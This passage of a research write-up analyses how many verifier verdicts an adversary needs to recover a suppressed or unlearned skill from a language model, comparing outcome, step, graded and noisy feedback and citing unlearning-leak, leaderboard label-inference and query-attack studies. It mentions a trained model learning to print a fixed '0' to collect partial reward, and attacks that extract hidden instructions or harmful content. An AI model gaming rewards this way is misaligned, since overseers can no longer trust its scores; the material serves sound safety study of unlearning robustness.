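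This model was learning a procedure it had never carried out reliably, not recovering a suppressed one, but the same condition plausibly applies to suppressed models. Verdicts on easy prompts help with hard ones if both need the same change in the model, and sharing a subject is not enough. An adversary can test for this with little effort by training on the easy prompts and checking whether the odds of success on the hard ones change.

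### Sharpening or new ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning from verdicts gives models new abilities or only makes them more likely to produce answers they could already reach, which is called "sharpening". Sharpening is enough for an adversary to recover a skill that is intact and sometimes appears in the model's answers. The dispute matters for skills whose starting odds are so low that no right answer appears during training.

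*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes a prominent case for sharpening by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the trained models did much better with a few tries per problem, but the originals often caught up when both got many. Cai, Fang and colleagues found the same pattern in five models on mathematics problems in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Ordinary training lowered the share of problems that a model could solve within 256 tries by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

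*OMEGA* (2025) also supports this view. It reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that required both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

The evidence for new abilities is also substantial. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used arithmetic puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The training set left out every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. The original model very rarely used these forms where they were needed, even with 512 times the training budget. After training on the other puzzles, the model learned to produce these forms.

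*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model suddenly mastering problems that it had never solved in repeated tries before training. However, that training began with rewards for partial success and moved to pass-or-fail rewards later. Cai and colleagues also trained models past their original limit, so that they solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 tries than before training. But each round began by giving the model a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. Neither result shows that a model can learn from pass-or-fail verdicts alone to solve problems it initially never solves.

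Papers disagree most sharply about whether a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that it can if it has already learned the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the model had already seen some combined examples, and notes that this conflicts with earlier work.

In Qu's experiment, three small models learned to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. Each model performed either operation alone almost perfectly, but in 9,600 tries none solved a test problem that required a sequence of both. After identical training on verdicts, two of the models still scored zero and the third scored 48%.

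According to the training logs, this happened because the third model started with a handful of successes in 128,000 tries. It had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. Teaching the models a few combined examples had a similar effect. With 100 examples, one of the two stuck models started at 6% and reached 45% after training on verdicts.

Sharpening in the narrow sense, which means making a model's likely answers even likelier, does not explain all the gains from training, even on problems the original model sometimes solves. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They tried to reproduce the gain by sampling from the original model in a way that sharpened its answers, but accuracy on these problems did not consistently improve.

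They then let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin every answer with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35%. A small early difference can have large effects because each token influences everything the model writes after it. For a suppressed skill, this result makes a shared switch more plausible, since one opening word raised the odds of success across a set of different problems.

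Both camps' results are compatible with the theory. Pass-or-fail training works when the model produces some right answers on the target prompts, or on other prompts that need the same change. For an adversary, the practical question is how often deliberately suppressed models produce such answers.

### Measured starting odds

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, come closest to measuring this. They drew 200 answers per question from models that had unlearned facts about invented authors, and used another model to judge whether each answer gave the fact away. From these samples they estimated the chance of at least one leak in a given number of tries:

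| Model | 1 try | 8 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

A model retrained without the facts (last row) still "leaked" on 62.2% of questions within 128 tries, which must reflect lucky guesses or a lenient judge. In a similar test on news articles, a model retrained without the relevant article still gave the right new number for a Polish bus route in one of 64 tries. Only leakage above the retrained model's rate is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge, and for NPO that excess is about 12 percentage points at 128 tries. This makes it hard to accept at face value Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that most unlearning gives only an illusion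 of forgetting.

The table shows that the odds vary widely between questions. If every question had LoUK's average odds of 4.9%, 128 tries would expose 99.8% of the answers. They exposed only 60.2%, so many questions must have far lower odds. For NPO, halving the share of questions still without a leak takes roughly twenty times as many tries. An adversary who needs most of the answers would need a large number of verdicts if each answer had to be recovered separately.

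RULE-GradDiff, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and trains it against whatever leaks. The resulting model's average odds of giving a right answer are about one in a thousand, at which recovering each answer takes 3,000 verdicts. Most questions take more, because the odds are spread unevenly across them. The model also scores far below the one that never knew the facts. Ignorance alone would not produce so few lucky guesses, so training must have pushed right answers down, and the low odds do not show that the knowledge is gone.

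Starting odds also depend on how the adversary samples. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the few most likely tokens at each step, extra tries revealed almost nothing more. A provider that fixes the sampling settings can therefore make α much lower for its customers than for someone who holds the weights.

Very low odds occur in ordinary models too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The models' single most direct answer was right 21% of the time on average, and choosing among the samples with a perfect verifier raised this to 44%. On the other 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so α is probably below 0.3% for those questions.

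The models still encoded some of those answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it. Extracting such facts through outcome verdicts on sampled answers would be very slow, at least when done one question at a time.

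Larger models store more facts but still have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models reason first cuts that failure rate to 11–12%, so the same weights can have different starting odds depending on whether the model reasons before answering.

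The difficulty often lies in the first token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one very unlikely token makes α tiny. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Depending on the model, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy. The models rarely produced the right first token on their own because they gave a wrong one a higher probability.

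An adversary who gets only outcome verdicts cannot tell whether the model could produce everything after the first token or none of the answer, because a rejection looks the same in both cases.

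## Verifiers that give partial credit

A combination lock with six dials and ten digits per dial has a million codes. If the lock opens only when all six dials are right, someone trying codes one by one needs about 500,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, they can solve the dials one at a time, which takes an average of 5.5 tries per dial and 33 for the whole lock.

A combination lock with N dials and k digits on each has k^N possible codes but only Nk settings of individual dials. Likewise, a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible values, but there are only 500,000 ways to choose one token at one position.

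Each click is a verdict on a single step. A verifier can also score a whole answer on a scale, such as 7 out of 10, or return only the total for many answers, like a school that reports only the final mark of an exam.

### Verdicts on each step

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu worked out what step verdicts are worth in the same simplified language model for which they proved the base-model barrier. As before, the current model first tries each prompt once. If it fails, the method builds an answer one token at a time. It draws a candidate token, half the time from the original model and half the time at random, and submits the answer so far. It keeps the first candidate that the verifier accepts and moves on to the next position. The finished answer then serves as a training example. To bring the error on new prompts down to ε, the number of verdicts this takes is, apart from constants and logarithms:

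Q ≈ (N/LQ_token(ε) + 1/ε)/γ²

Here γ is again the margin between right and wrong tokens, and LQ_token is the token-level Likelihood Quantile. The hardest token in each prompt's answer is the one the original model is least likely to get right when all earlier tokens are correct. LQ_token(ε) is the original model's probability of getting that token right at the cutoff where the adversary gives up on the hardest share ε of prompts. Random guessing gets any token right with probability 1/k, so the first term never needs to exceed Nk. With outcome verdicts, the corresponding limit is k^N.

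The exponential disappears because the tries needed for successive tokens add up instead of multiplying. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each right token a probability of 1/2. The whole answer is then right about once in a million tries. With a verdict on every token, each position takes two tries on average, so the answer takes 40. If γ is 0.1 and ε is 5%, the formulas say recovery takes about 105 million outcome verdicts, compared with about 6,000 step verdicts.

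Step verdicts save much less when one token causes most of the difficulty, as often happens when models fail to recall a fact. If the right first token has a probability of 1/1,000 and each of nine later tokens 0.9, finding the answer takes about 2,600 outcome verdicts or 1,010 step verdicts. Step verdicts save the most on long answers in which the model is a little unsure at many points.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also repeated their 128-token experiment with step verdicts. The odds of success rose on the four groups of prompts where they had stayed practically zero with outcome verdicts. This run had far more feedback, since checking every token can take 128 verdicts per answer. But even 128 times as many outcome verdicts, about 500 million, would probably not have produced a single success at odds below one in a trillion.

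The theorem assumes that each prompt has one right response and that the verifier accepts a partial answer exactly when it is the beginning of that response. This is a strong assumption, because anyone with such a verifier could find the answer without a model, in at most Nk verdicts. Having the verifier is therefore nearly the same as having the answers, and it is hard to see who could supply one for a skill that only the suppressed model has. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that they assume accurate step verdicts and leave open how to learn them.

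An adversary could try to build a step verifier from outcome verdicts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which is to have the model complete a partial answer many times, score the completions, and train a second model to predict their average score. For pass-or-fail tasks, that average is the chance that a completion passes. In the 20-token example, it is about one in 524,000 after the right first token and zero after a wrong one. Telling the two apart takes on the order of half a million completions, each with its own verdict, so a step verifier built this way does not get around low starting odds.

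Step verdicts can be exponentially better than outcome verdicts for finding right answers, but their advantage is much smaller for learning from data that already contain them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the answer. The proof requires good "coverage", which roughly means that the training data include enough of the behaviour the learner should end up with. A model that succeeds once in a million tries does not produce such data, so the result does not contradict the exponential gap.

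*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports the best-known experiment on the second situation. It trained models to judge mathematical solutions, using either a label for each step or one label per solution. The judges then picked the best of 500 answers to each problem. Those trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. However, the experiment measured the amount of data in solutions, and one solution supplies many step labels, so the comparison does not measure the gain per verdict.

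### Graded scores and error messages

A graded score can work almost as well as a verdict on each step if it shows how far an answer is right. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys how many evaluations a search needs under different scoring rules. One rule counts how many bits of a guess match a hidden string before the first mistake. Finding a string of n bits then takes about n/2 tries, because each score locates the first wrong bit, the learner flips it, and on average one more bit after it is already right by chance. A 20-bit string takes about ten tries, compared with about 524,000 if the learner is told only whether the whole guess is right. If the learner doesn't know the order in which the rule counts the bits, the number of tries still grows only in proportion to n log log n.

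*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to feedback in words. The paper measures difficulty by the longest series of tries in which each try can still reveal something about the reward that feedback on earlier tries did not settle. The table applies the paper's results to an answer of N steps with k options each, and to the lock. The figures are upper bounds that omit constants.

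| Reply to a wrong answer | Difficulty | Six-dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | k^N | 1,000,000 |
| The position of the first mistake | Nk | 60 |
| The first mistake and its correction | N | 6 |
| The whole right answer | Constant | 1 |

These results assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, that its list of possible explanations includes the true one, and that the feedback does not systematically favour a false one. Xu and colleagues point out that their measure can overstate the difficulty. If a reply reveals only the best action, the measure can be infinite even though the learner needs only one try.

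Real error messages fall between the first two rows. A failed program may produce "division by zero", a line number and the input that caused the crash. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used such messages to train Qwen3-8B on competitive programming. After each attempt, their method adds the message to the prompt and measures how this changes the probability the model assigns to each token of its program. It then trains the model to assign those revised probabilities without the message.

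The trained model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% after group-based training on pass-or-fail rewards. It reached 41.2% with a quarter as many generated answers. On very hard problems, where 64 tries had less than a 3% chance of including a success, the method needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Unlike group-based training, it can also learn before the first success.

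It matters to an adversary that the benefit lasts after the feedback stops. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method that trains a model to give on its first attempt the kind of answer it would otherwise give only after feedback. This works only if the feedback helps the model, a condition that *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states explicitly. If a suppressed model does no better after reading an error message, its revised answers are not useful for training.

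The measured savings, a factor of three or four, are useful but far from exponential. One likely reason is that an error message shows where a program broke but often doesn't show how to fix it.

### One total for many answers

In the board game Mastermind, one player hides a row of four pegs, each in one of six colours, and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player reports how many pegs have the right colour in the right place, and how many more have a right colour in the wrong place. There are 1,296 possible rows, so a player who heard only "right" or "wrong" would need about 650 guesses on average. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2020) reports that Donald Knuth showed five guesses are always enough with the fuller feedback, and that later work brought the average down to 4.34.

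A Mastermind reply can take more than two values, which changes the counting bound. To identify one of M possibilities in Q queries, with V possible values per reply, the learner needs V^Q to be at least M. Suppose the six-dial lock shows how many dials are right, but not which ones. There are seven possible replies, so seven tries can distinguish at most 823,543 of the lock's million codes, and some codes need at least eight tries. Changing one dial at a time and watching the total identifies any code in at most 49 tries.

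Early replies in Mastermind usually give little information, because a player who knows nothing gets few positions right. Even so, Martinsson and Su proved that when the reply gives only the number of correct positions, the number of guesses needed for n positions and k colours grows only in proportion to n log k/log n + k. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the k term dominates, since almost every early guess scores zero. Ignoring constants, the total is in the tens of thousands, far fewer than the roughly 10^47 possible sequences.

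An accuracy score on a test works the same way, with each question as a position and each possible answer as a colour. For true-or-false questions, this is the problem of finding counterfeit coins with a scale, which mathematicians have studied since 1960. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that about 2n/log₂ n random weighings are enough for n coins. By that formula, about 200 accuracy scores would reveal the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions, compared with 1,000 verdicts for checking each question individually.

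*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simulated a crude attack in which a contestant submits random answers to 1,000 two-option questions, reverses the answers in every submission that scores below half, and combines all the submissions by majority vote. Within 1,000 submissions, the score rose from 50% to 80%, although the contestant had learned nothing about the subject. *The Ladder* (2015) analyses the same weakness and proposes reporting a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best.

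More options per question make the contestant's task harder. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that, in the most relevant range, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of options. They also tried to inflate a good image classifier's score on ImageNet, a test with 50,000 images and 1,000 categories. Their best method gained about three percentage points with 5,000 submissions.

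A more precise score can reveal far more. Many competitions use log-loss, which rewards a contestant for assigning high probabilities to the right labels. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, showed that one such score can reveal every label in a test. In their example, five items each have a label of 0 or 1. The contestant assigns each item a different prime number p, here 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and submits p/(p + 1) as the probability that its label is 1. If the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the score is about 0.747. Undoing the logarithm gives the product of the probabilities assigned to the true labels:

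1/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 1/8 × 11/12 = 165/6,912

The contestant knows the denominator in advance, since it is the product of all the p + 1 terms. The numerator, 165, is 3 × 5 × 11, and no other set of primes has that product. The second, third and fifth labels must therefore be 1.

With unlimited precision, this works for any number of labels. With 64-bit numbers, Aggarwal and colleagues need roughly one more score for every thousand labels, ignoring constants. Noise in the scores doesn't remove the leak, but decoding a single noisy score can take time exponential in the number of labels. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) extends the result to many other scoring formulas, and *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) covers competitions that score only a fixed, undisclosed part of the test set.

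These methods recover labels rather than a skill. But someone who has inferred the labels can use them to grade as many answers to those questions as they like. Limiting submissions therefore offers little protection if each reply is a precise number that the contestant can influence through what they submit.

### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this way of counting to attacks on language models. Suppose an attacker wants to identify one of K equally likely possibilities and will accept a chance of error ε. If each reply reveals I bits about the target on average, the attacker needs at least this many queries:

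Q ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I

For a six-digit number, an error of 5% and replies that carry one bit each, the formula gives 18 queries. The counting bound gives 20, so the formula is slightly loose but sound.

The experiments covered seven models and three tasks: disclosing hidden instructions, producing harmful content and reproducing articles that the model had unlearned. They also varied how much of the model's output the attacker saw. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Adding the model's numerical scores for possible tokens cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the bits per reply roughly halved the number of queries. These are queries to the model itself, so the counts do not translate directly into numbers of verdicts from an outside verifier.

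The paper's main theorem is meant to cover every kind of target, but it fails when the target has only two possible values. According to the theorem, an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries to get the error down to ε. Suppose the target is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the reply always gives it correctly. Then I is one bit, and one query is enough to recover the target with no chance of error. Yet the theorem's lower bound is ten queries for an error of 0.1%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

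Noise does not rescue it. If each reply is independently right 90% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits, and the theorem demands 19 queries for an error of 0.1%. But the majority of nine such replies is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The proof starts from a valid inequality, which for an evenly balanced yes-or-no target gives:

Q ≥ (1 − H(ε))/I

Here H is the entropy formula used earlier for the information in a verdict. This bound never exceeds 1/I, because a yes-or-no target contains only one bit. The proof then replaces the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which does not follow.

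A logarithm of 1/ε belongs in the theory of noisy replies, where the attacker repeats a question to become more certain. There it appears with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how strongly a typical reply favours the true value over the false one and is about 2.5 bits in the 90% example. The paper's appendix calls this divergence mutual information. It also assumes that every reply is possible under both values, which excludes the noiseless case. The experimental finding that fuller disclosure reduces the number of queries does not depend on the theorem.

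### When partial credit misleads

Partial credit helps only if a higher score usually means the right answer is closer. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a program a little credit for each stage it completes, such as loading the data or training a model, so a program that fails while saving its results scores higher than one that fails at the start. This seems sensible because every complete solution has to pass through those stages.

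The share of tests that a program passes is less reliable. If 18 of 20 tests are easy, a program that cannot handle the hard part of the problem still scores 90%. *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that rewarding partial success has a built-in bias that misguides training, and proposes weighting tests by difficulty.

*Agnostics* (2025) reports that a model learning to program often learned to ignore the problem and print a fixed string such as "0". It received a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. If a serious attempt succeeds 5% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, and crashes otherwise, its average reward is 0.14, while printing "0" reliably gets 0.2. With half of serious attempts crashing, their average reward exceeds 0.2 only when more than 12.5% succeed. The less often a suppressed model succeeds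 at first, the more the adversary needs partial credit, but the more likely training is to settle on output that gets only partial credit.

Scores for overlap with a reference text have a similar weakness. Kaneko and Baldwin counted an unlearned article as recovered if it scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A 20-word passage with four wrong numbers can reach that score. This may be a reasonable standard for an encyclopaedia article, but it would count useless answers as successes for instructions whose value lies in the numbers. A judge that rewards confident, technical prose creates the same problem.

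Dead ends are harder to detect because each step can look right. A proof checker may accept every line of an argument that never reaches the theorem. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a mild case in which the score for each step arrives one step late. A method that uses the score only to choose the next step then does no better than the original model. They remedy this by letting the method erase recent steps, so that it can undo a choice that led to a bad score.

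The sooner a dead end shows, the fewer tries it wastes. Suppose every dial on the lock clicks at one wrong digit as well as at the right one. If the next dial doesn't click after a wrong choice, the person can go back one dial and lose only a few tries. If the later dials click regardless, the person can only narrow each dial to two digits and has to test whole codes again. That leaves 64 codes with six dials, but more than a million with 20.

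## Verifiers that make mistakes

Even a verifier that only accepts or rejects can give the wrong verdict. How much this hinders an adversary depends on whether the mistake would recur. Random errors can be averaged out by repeating the check. For example, if a laboratory assay misreads one sample in twenty because of stray contamination, a second run will usually give the right reading. Repetition doesn't correct fixed errors, such as a misprint in an answer key, which produces the same wrong verdict each time the same answer is checked.

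### Twenty questions with wrong replies

Fresh errors are cheap to correct when the learner can ask any yes-or-no question. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, give a formula of Rényi's for the case where each reply is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Finding one of n possibilities then takes about this many questions:

Q ≈ log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

H is again the entropy formula. If 10% of replies are wrong, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many questions, so finding a six-digit number takes about 38 questions instead of 20. The total rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. At 40%, finding the same number takes nearly 700 questions.

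Deliberate lies are harder to handle than random errors. If an opponent may lie once in 20 questions, the learner has to allow for 21 cases, one with no lie and one for a lie in each of the 20 replies. Ellis and Nyman (2009), in *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel*, give the resulting limit of 2^20/21, so 20 questions can single out one of at most about 50,000 numbers instead of one of a million. For a million numbers, each additional lie requires only about four more questions. But if the opponent may lie in a fixed share of the replies, Dagan and colleagues report that the learner can be sure of success only when that share is below one third. A learner can overcome random errors at any rate below one half, so a provider that adds fresh noise to its replies slows an attacker but doesn't stop them.

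### Finding a rare right answer

An adversary who can only submit finished answers has a harder problem, because most of the answers are wrong. Suppose α is 1/1000 and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 4,995 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the accepted answers are right.

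If the verifier's errors are independent each time it checks an answer, the adversary can test the accepted answers again. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Two acceptances raise the probability to 27%, three to 87% and four to 99%.

This doesn't take four verdicts per answer, because most wrong answers are rejected on the first. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, worked out how best to distribute the tests. They imagine an endless bag of coins in which a share α are "heavy" and land heads more often than the rest. The player wants to find a heavy coin in as few tosses as possible. For the adversary, each answer is a coin, each verdict is a toss and an acceptance is heads.

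The best strategy is always to toss the coin with the strongest record so far, counting an untested coin as neutral. In the example, the adversary drops an answer once its rejections outnumber its acceptances, and stops when some answer has four more acceptances than rejections. This takes about 1,170 verdicts on average, only about 17% more than the 1,000 needed with a perfect verifier.

Chandrasekaran and Karp also proved an upper limit on the average number of tosses. In terms of Youden's index J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate (FPR) minus the false-negative rate (FNR), it is:

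Q ≤ (64/J²) × [(1 − α)/α + ln((1 − α)(1 − δ)/(αδ))]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the chosen answer is wrong, and must be reasonably small. The constant is very generous, which puts the limit for the example at about 80,000 verdicts. The formula is more useful for showing what determines the number of verdicts, which grows as 1/α and as 1/J². Halving J therefore quadruples the number, while lowering δ increases it only logarithmically.

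No strategy can do much better with a weak verifier. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, restate a lower bound that also grows as 1/(αJ²) when J is small. They show that testing every answer equally often can increase the total number of tests by a further factor of 1/α if each answer is tested too few times. An adversary rarely knows α or the verifier's error rates, but the paper gives strategies that don't need them and come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound, as long as the adversary can test promising answers more often than others.

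With retesting, false positives and false negatives slow the adversary about equally. A strict verifier that rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one has a J of 0.5, as does a lenient verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers but never rejects a right one. At an α of 1/1000, the adversary needs about 2,000 verdicts to find a right answer with either verifier. They have to go through twice as many answers with the strict verifier, and test each wrong answer twice on average with the lenient one.

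Training from verdicts normally checks each answer only once. Without retesting, an answer that the strict verifier accepts is always right, while one that the lenient verifier accepts is right about 0.2% of the time.

Both kinds of verifier exist in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With an α of 1/1000, an answer accepted by that judge would be right about once in 400 times, and it would need 13 independent acceptances in a row to be 99% likely to be right.

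Independent acceptances may be hard to get. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes because they often made the same mistakes. If the verifiers in the earlier example were as closely correlated, an answer accepted by all nine would have roughly a 27% chance of being right. More judges of the same kind would add little, so the adversary would need a different kind of check, such as running the program that the judges had only read.

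### How errors change training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what wrong verdicts do to group-based training, in which the program compares each try with the others at the same prompt. A verifier accepts a try with probability q = FPR + Jα, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Dividing by σ gives right answers an average advantage that exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability of a right answer then changes at this rate:

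dα/dt = η × (J/σ) × [α(1 − α)]²

Here t is the number of training steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The factor α(1 − α) appears twice, first because training needs both right and wrong answers to compare, and again because a given change in the model's internal scores barely moves a probability close to 0 or 1.

Everything on the right is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines whether α rises or falls. If J is positive, α rises towards 1. If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and α only drifts. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome, provided J stays positive.

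They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 10,000 programming problems. The model went through the problems twice, trying each one eight times per pass, which produced roughly 160,000 verdicts. They flipped some of these verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
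|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The switch at zero is clear, although random rewards have raised some other models' scores considerably. The evidence that noise leaves the outcome unchanged is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where those runs would have finished. Many training set-ups also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the accuracy in the equation settles at a level that depends on J, so noise lowers it however long training continues.

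The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 percentage points, and false positives did more harm. Rad and colleagues relate this to how quickly the last errors disappear, but their own formulas would favour the run with false positives late in training, when the error shrinks as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer and only as 1/t if it sometimes does. The start of training explains the difference better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives. Since the rate is proportional to 1/σ, learning should begin more than twice as fast without false positives.

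### Escaping from low starting odds

The gap widens as α gets smaller. When α is close to zero, the equation reduces to dα/dt = ηJα²/σ. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, σ is about √(Jα), because acceptances are as rare as right answers. Solving for the time it takes to escape from low odds gives:

t ≈ 2/(η√(Jα))

If the FPR has some fixed value f, acceptances of wrong answers soon outnumber those of right ones. Then σ stays near √(f(1 − f)) however small α is, and the escape time is:

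t ≈ √(f(1 − f))/(ηJα)

Lowering α from 1/100 to 1/10,000 therefore multiplies the escape time by 10 if the verifier gives no false positives and by about 100 if it does. The table shows how many steps, in multiples of 1/η, two verifiers with J = 0.9 take to reach 50% accuracy under the full equation.

| Starting odds | FPR 0%, FNR 10% | FPR 5%, FNR 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 21 | 34 |
| 1/10,000 | 211 | about 2,400 |

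The false positives make training about 1.6 times as long at 1/100 and more than eleven times as long at 1/10,000, although J is the same.

These figures assume an average over unlimited samples, but real groups are small. With an α of 1/10,000 and no false positives, a right answer in a very large group would get an advantage of about 100. In a group of eight, it can get at most about 2.6, and only about one such group in 1,250 contains a right answer. The square-root saving therefore disappears, and the escape time grows as 1/α even with a perfect verifier.

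In small groups, false positives harm training mainly by adding noise. With an FPR of 5%, a third of the groups with no right answer still contain a wrong one that the verifier accepts and training reinforces. Training then reinforces about 530 wrong answers for every right one. If the errors are random, these updates favour no particular wrong answer and should roughly cancel over many groups. But Rad and colleagues point out that the fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size, so they could easily outweigh the signal from the rare right answers.

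### Lucky guesses

A perfect answer key can also produce false positives if what matters is the skill behind the answer. Suppose a suppressed model uses its hidden skill on 1% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. The key accepts all of the skilled answers and a quarter of the guesses. As a test for the hidden skill, it therefore has an FPR of 25% and a J of 0.75, and only about 4% of the answers it accepts come from that skill. Gupta and Joshi similarly point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive.

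Lucky guesses make a rare skill hard even to detect. The model in this example scores 25.75%, compared with 25% for pure guessing, and that difference reaches twice the typical sampling error only after about 13,000 verdicts. If the questions asked for six-digit numbers instead, the same model would be right about once in 100 tries, and a single right answer would be strong evidence of the skill.

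Rechecking a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question doesn't expose it as a guess, because the answer key accepts the same letter every time. The adversary can instead ask several questions that depend on the same knowledge. With four options per question, random guessing gets four questions right only once in 256 tries, but the model also has to use its suppressed capability on all four to pass.

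We can learn little from multiple-choice results about how verifier errors affect a rare skill. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 250 graduate-level science questions. Its best score on other questions rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct verdicts, and to 60.3% with the verdicts flipped for 30% of the groups of answers. This is weak evidence of tolerance to noise, because there was only one run per setting, the gain was only about six points, and the model could already answer more than half the questions before training.

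### Errors that are not random

The best evidence that noise only slows learning comes from experiments that flip the verifier's verdicts at random. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the verdicts were reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct verdicts it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

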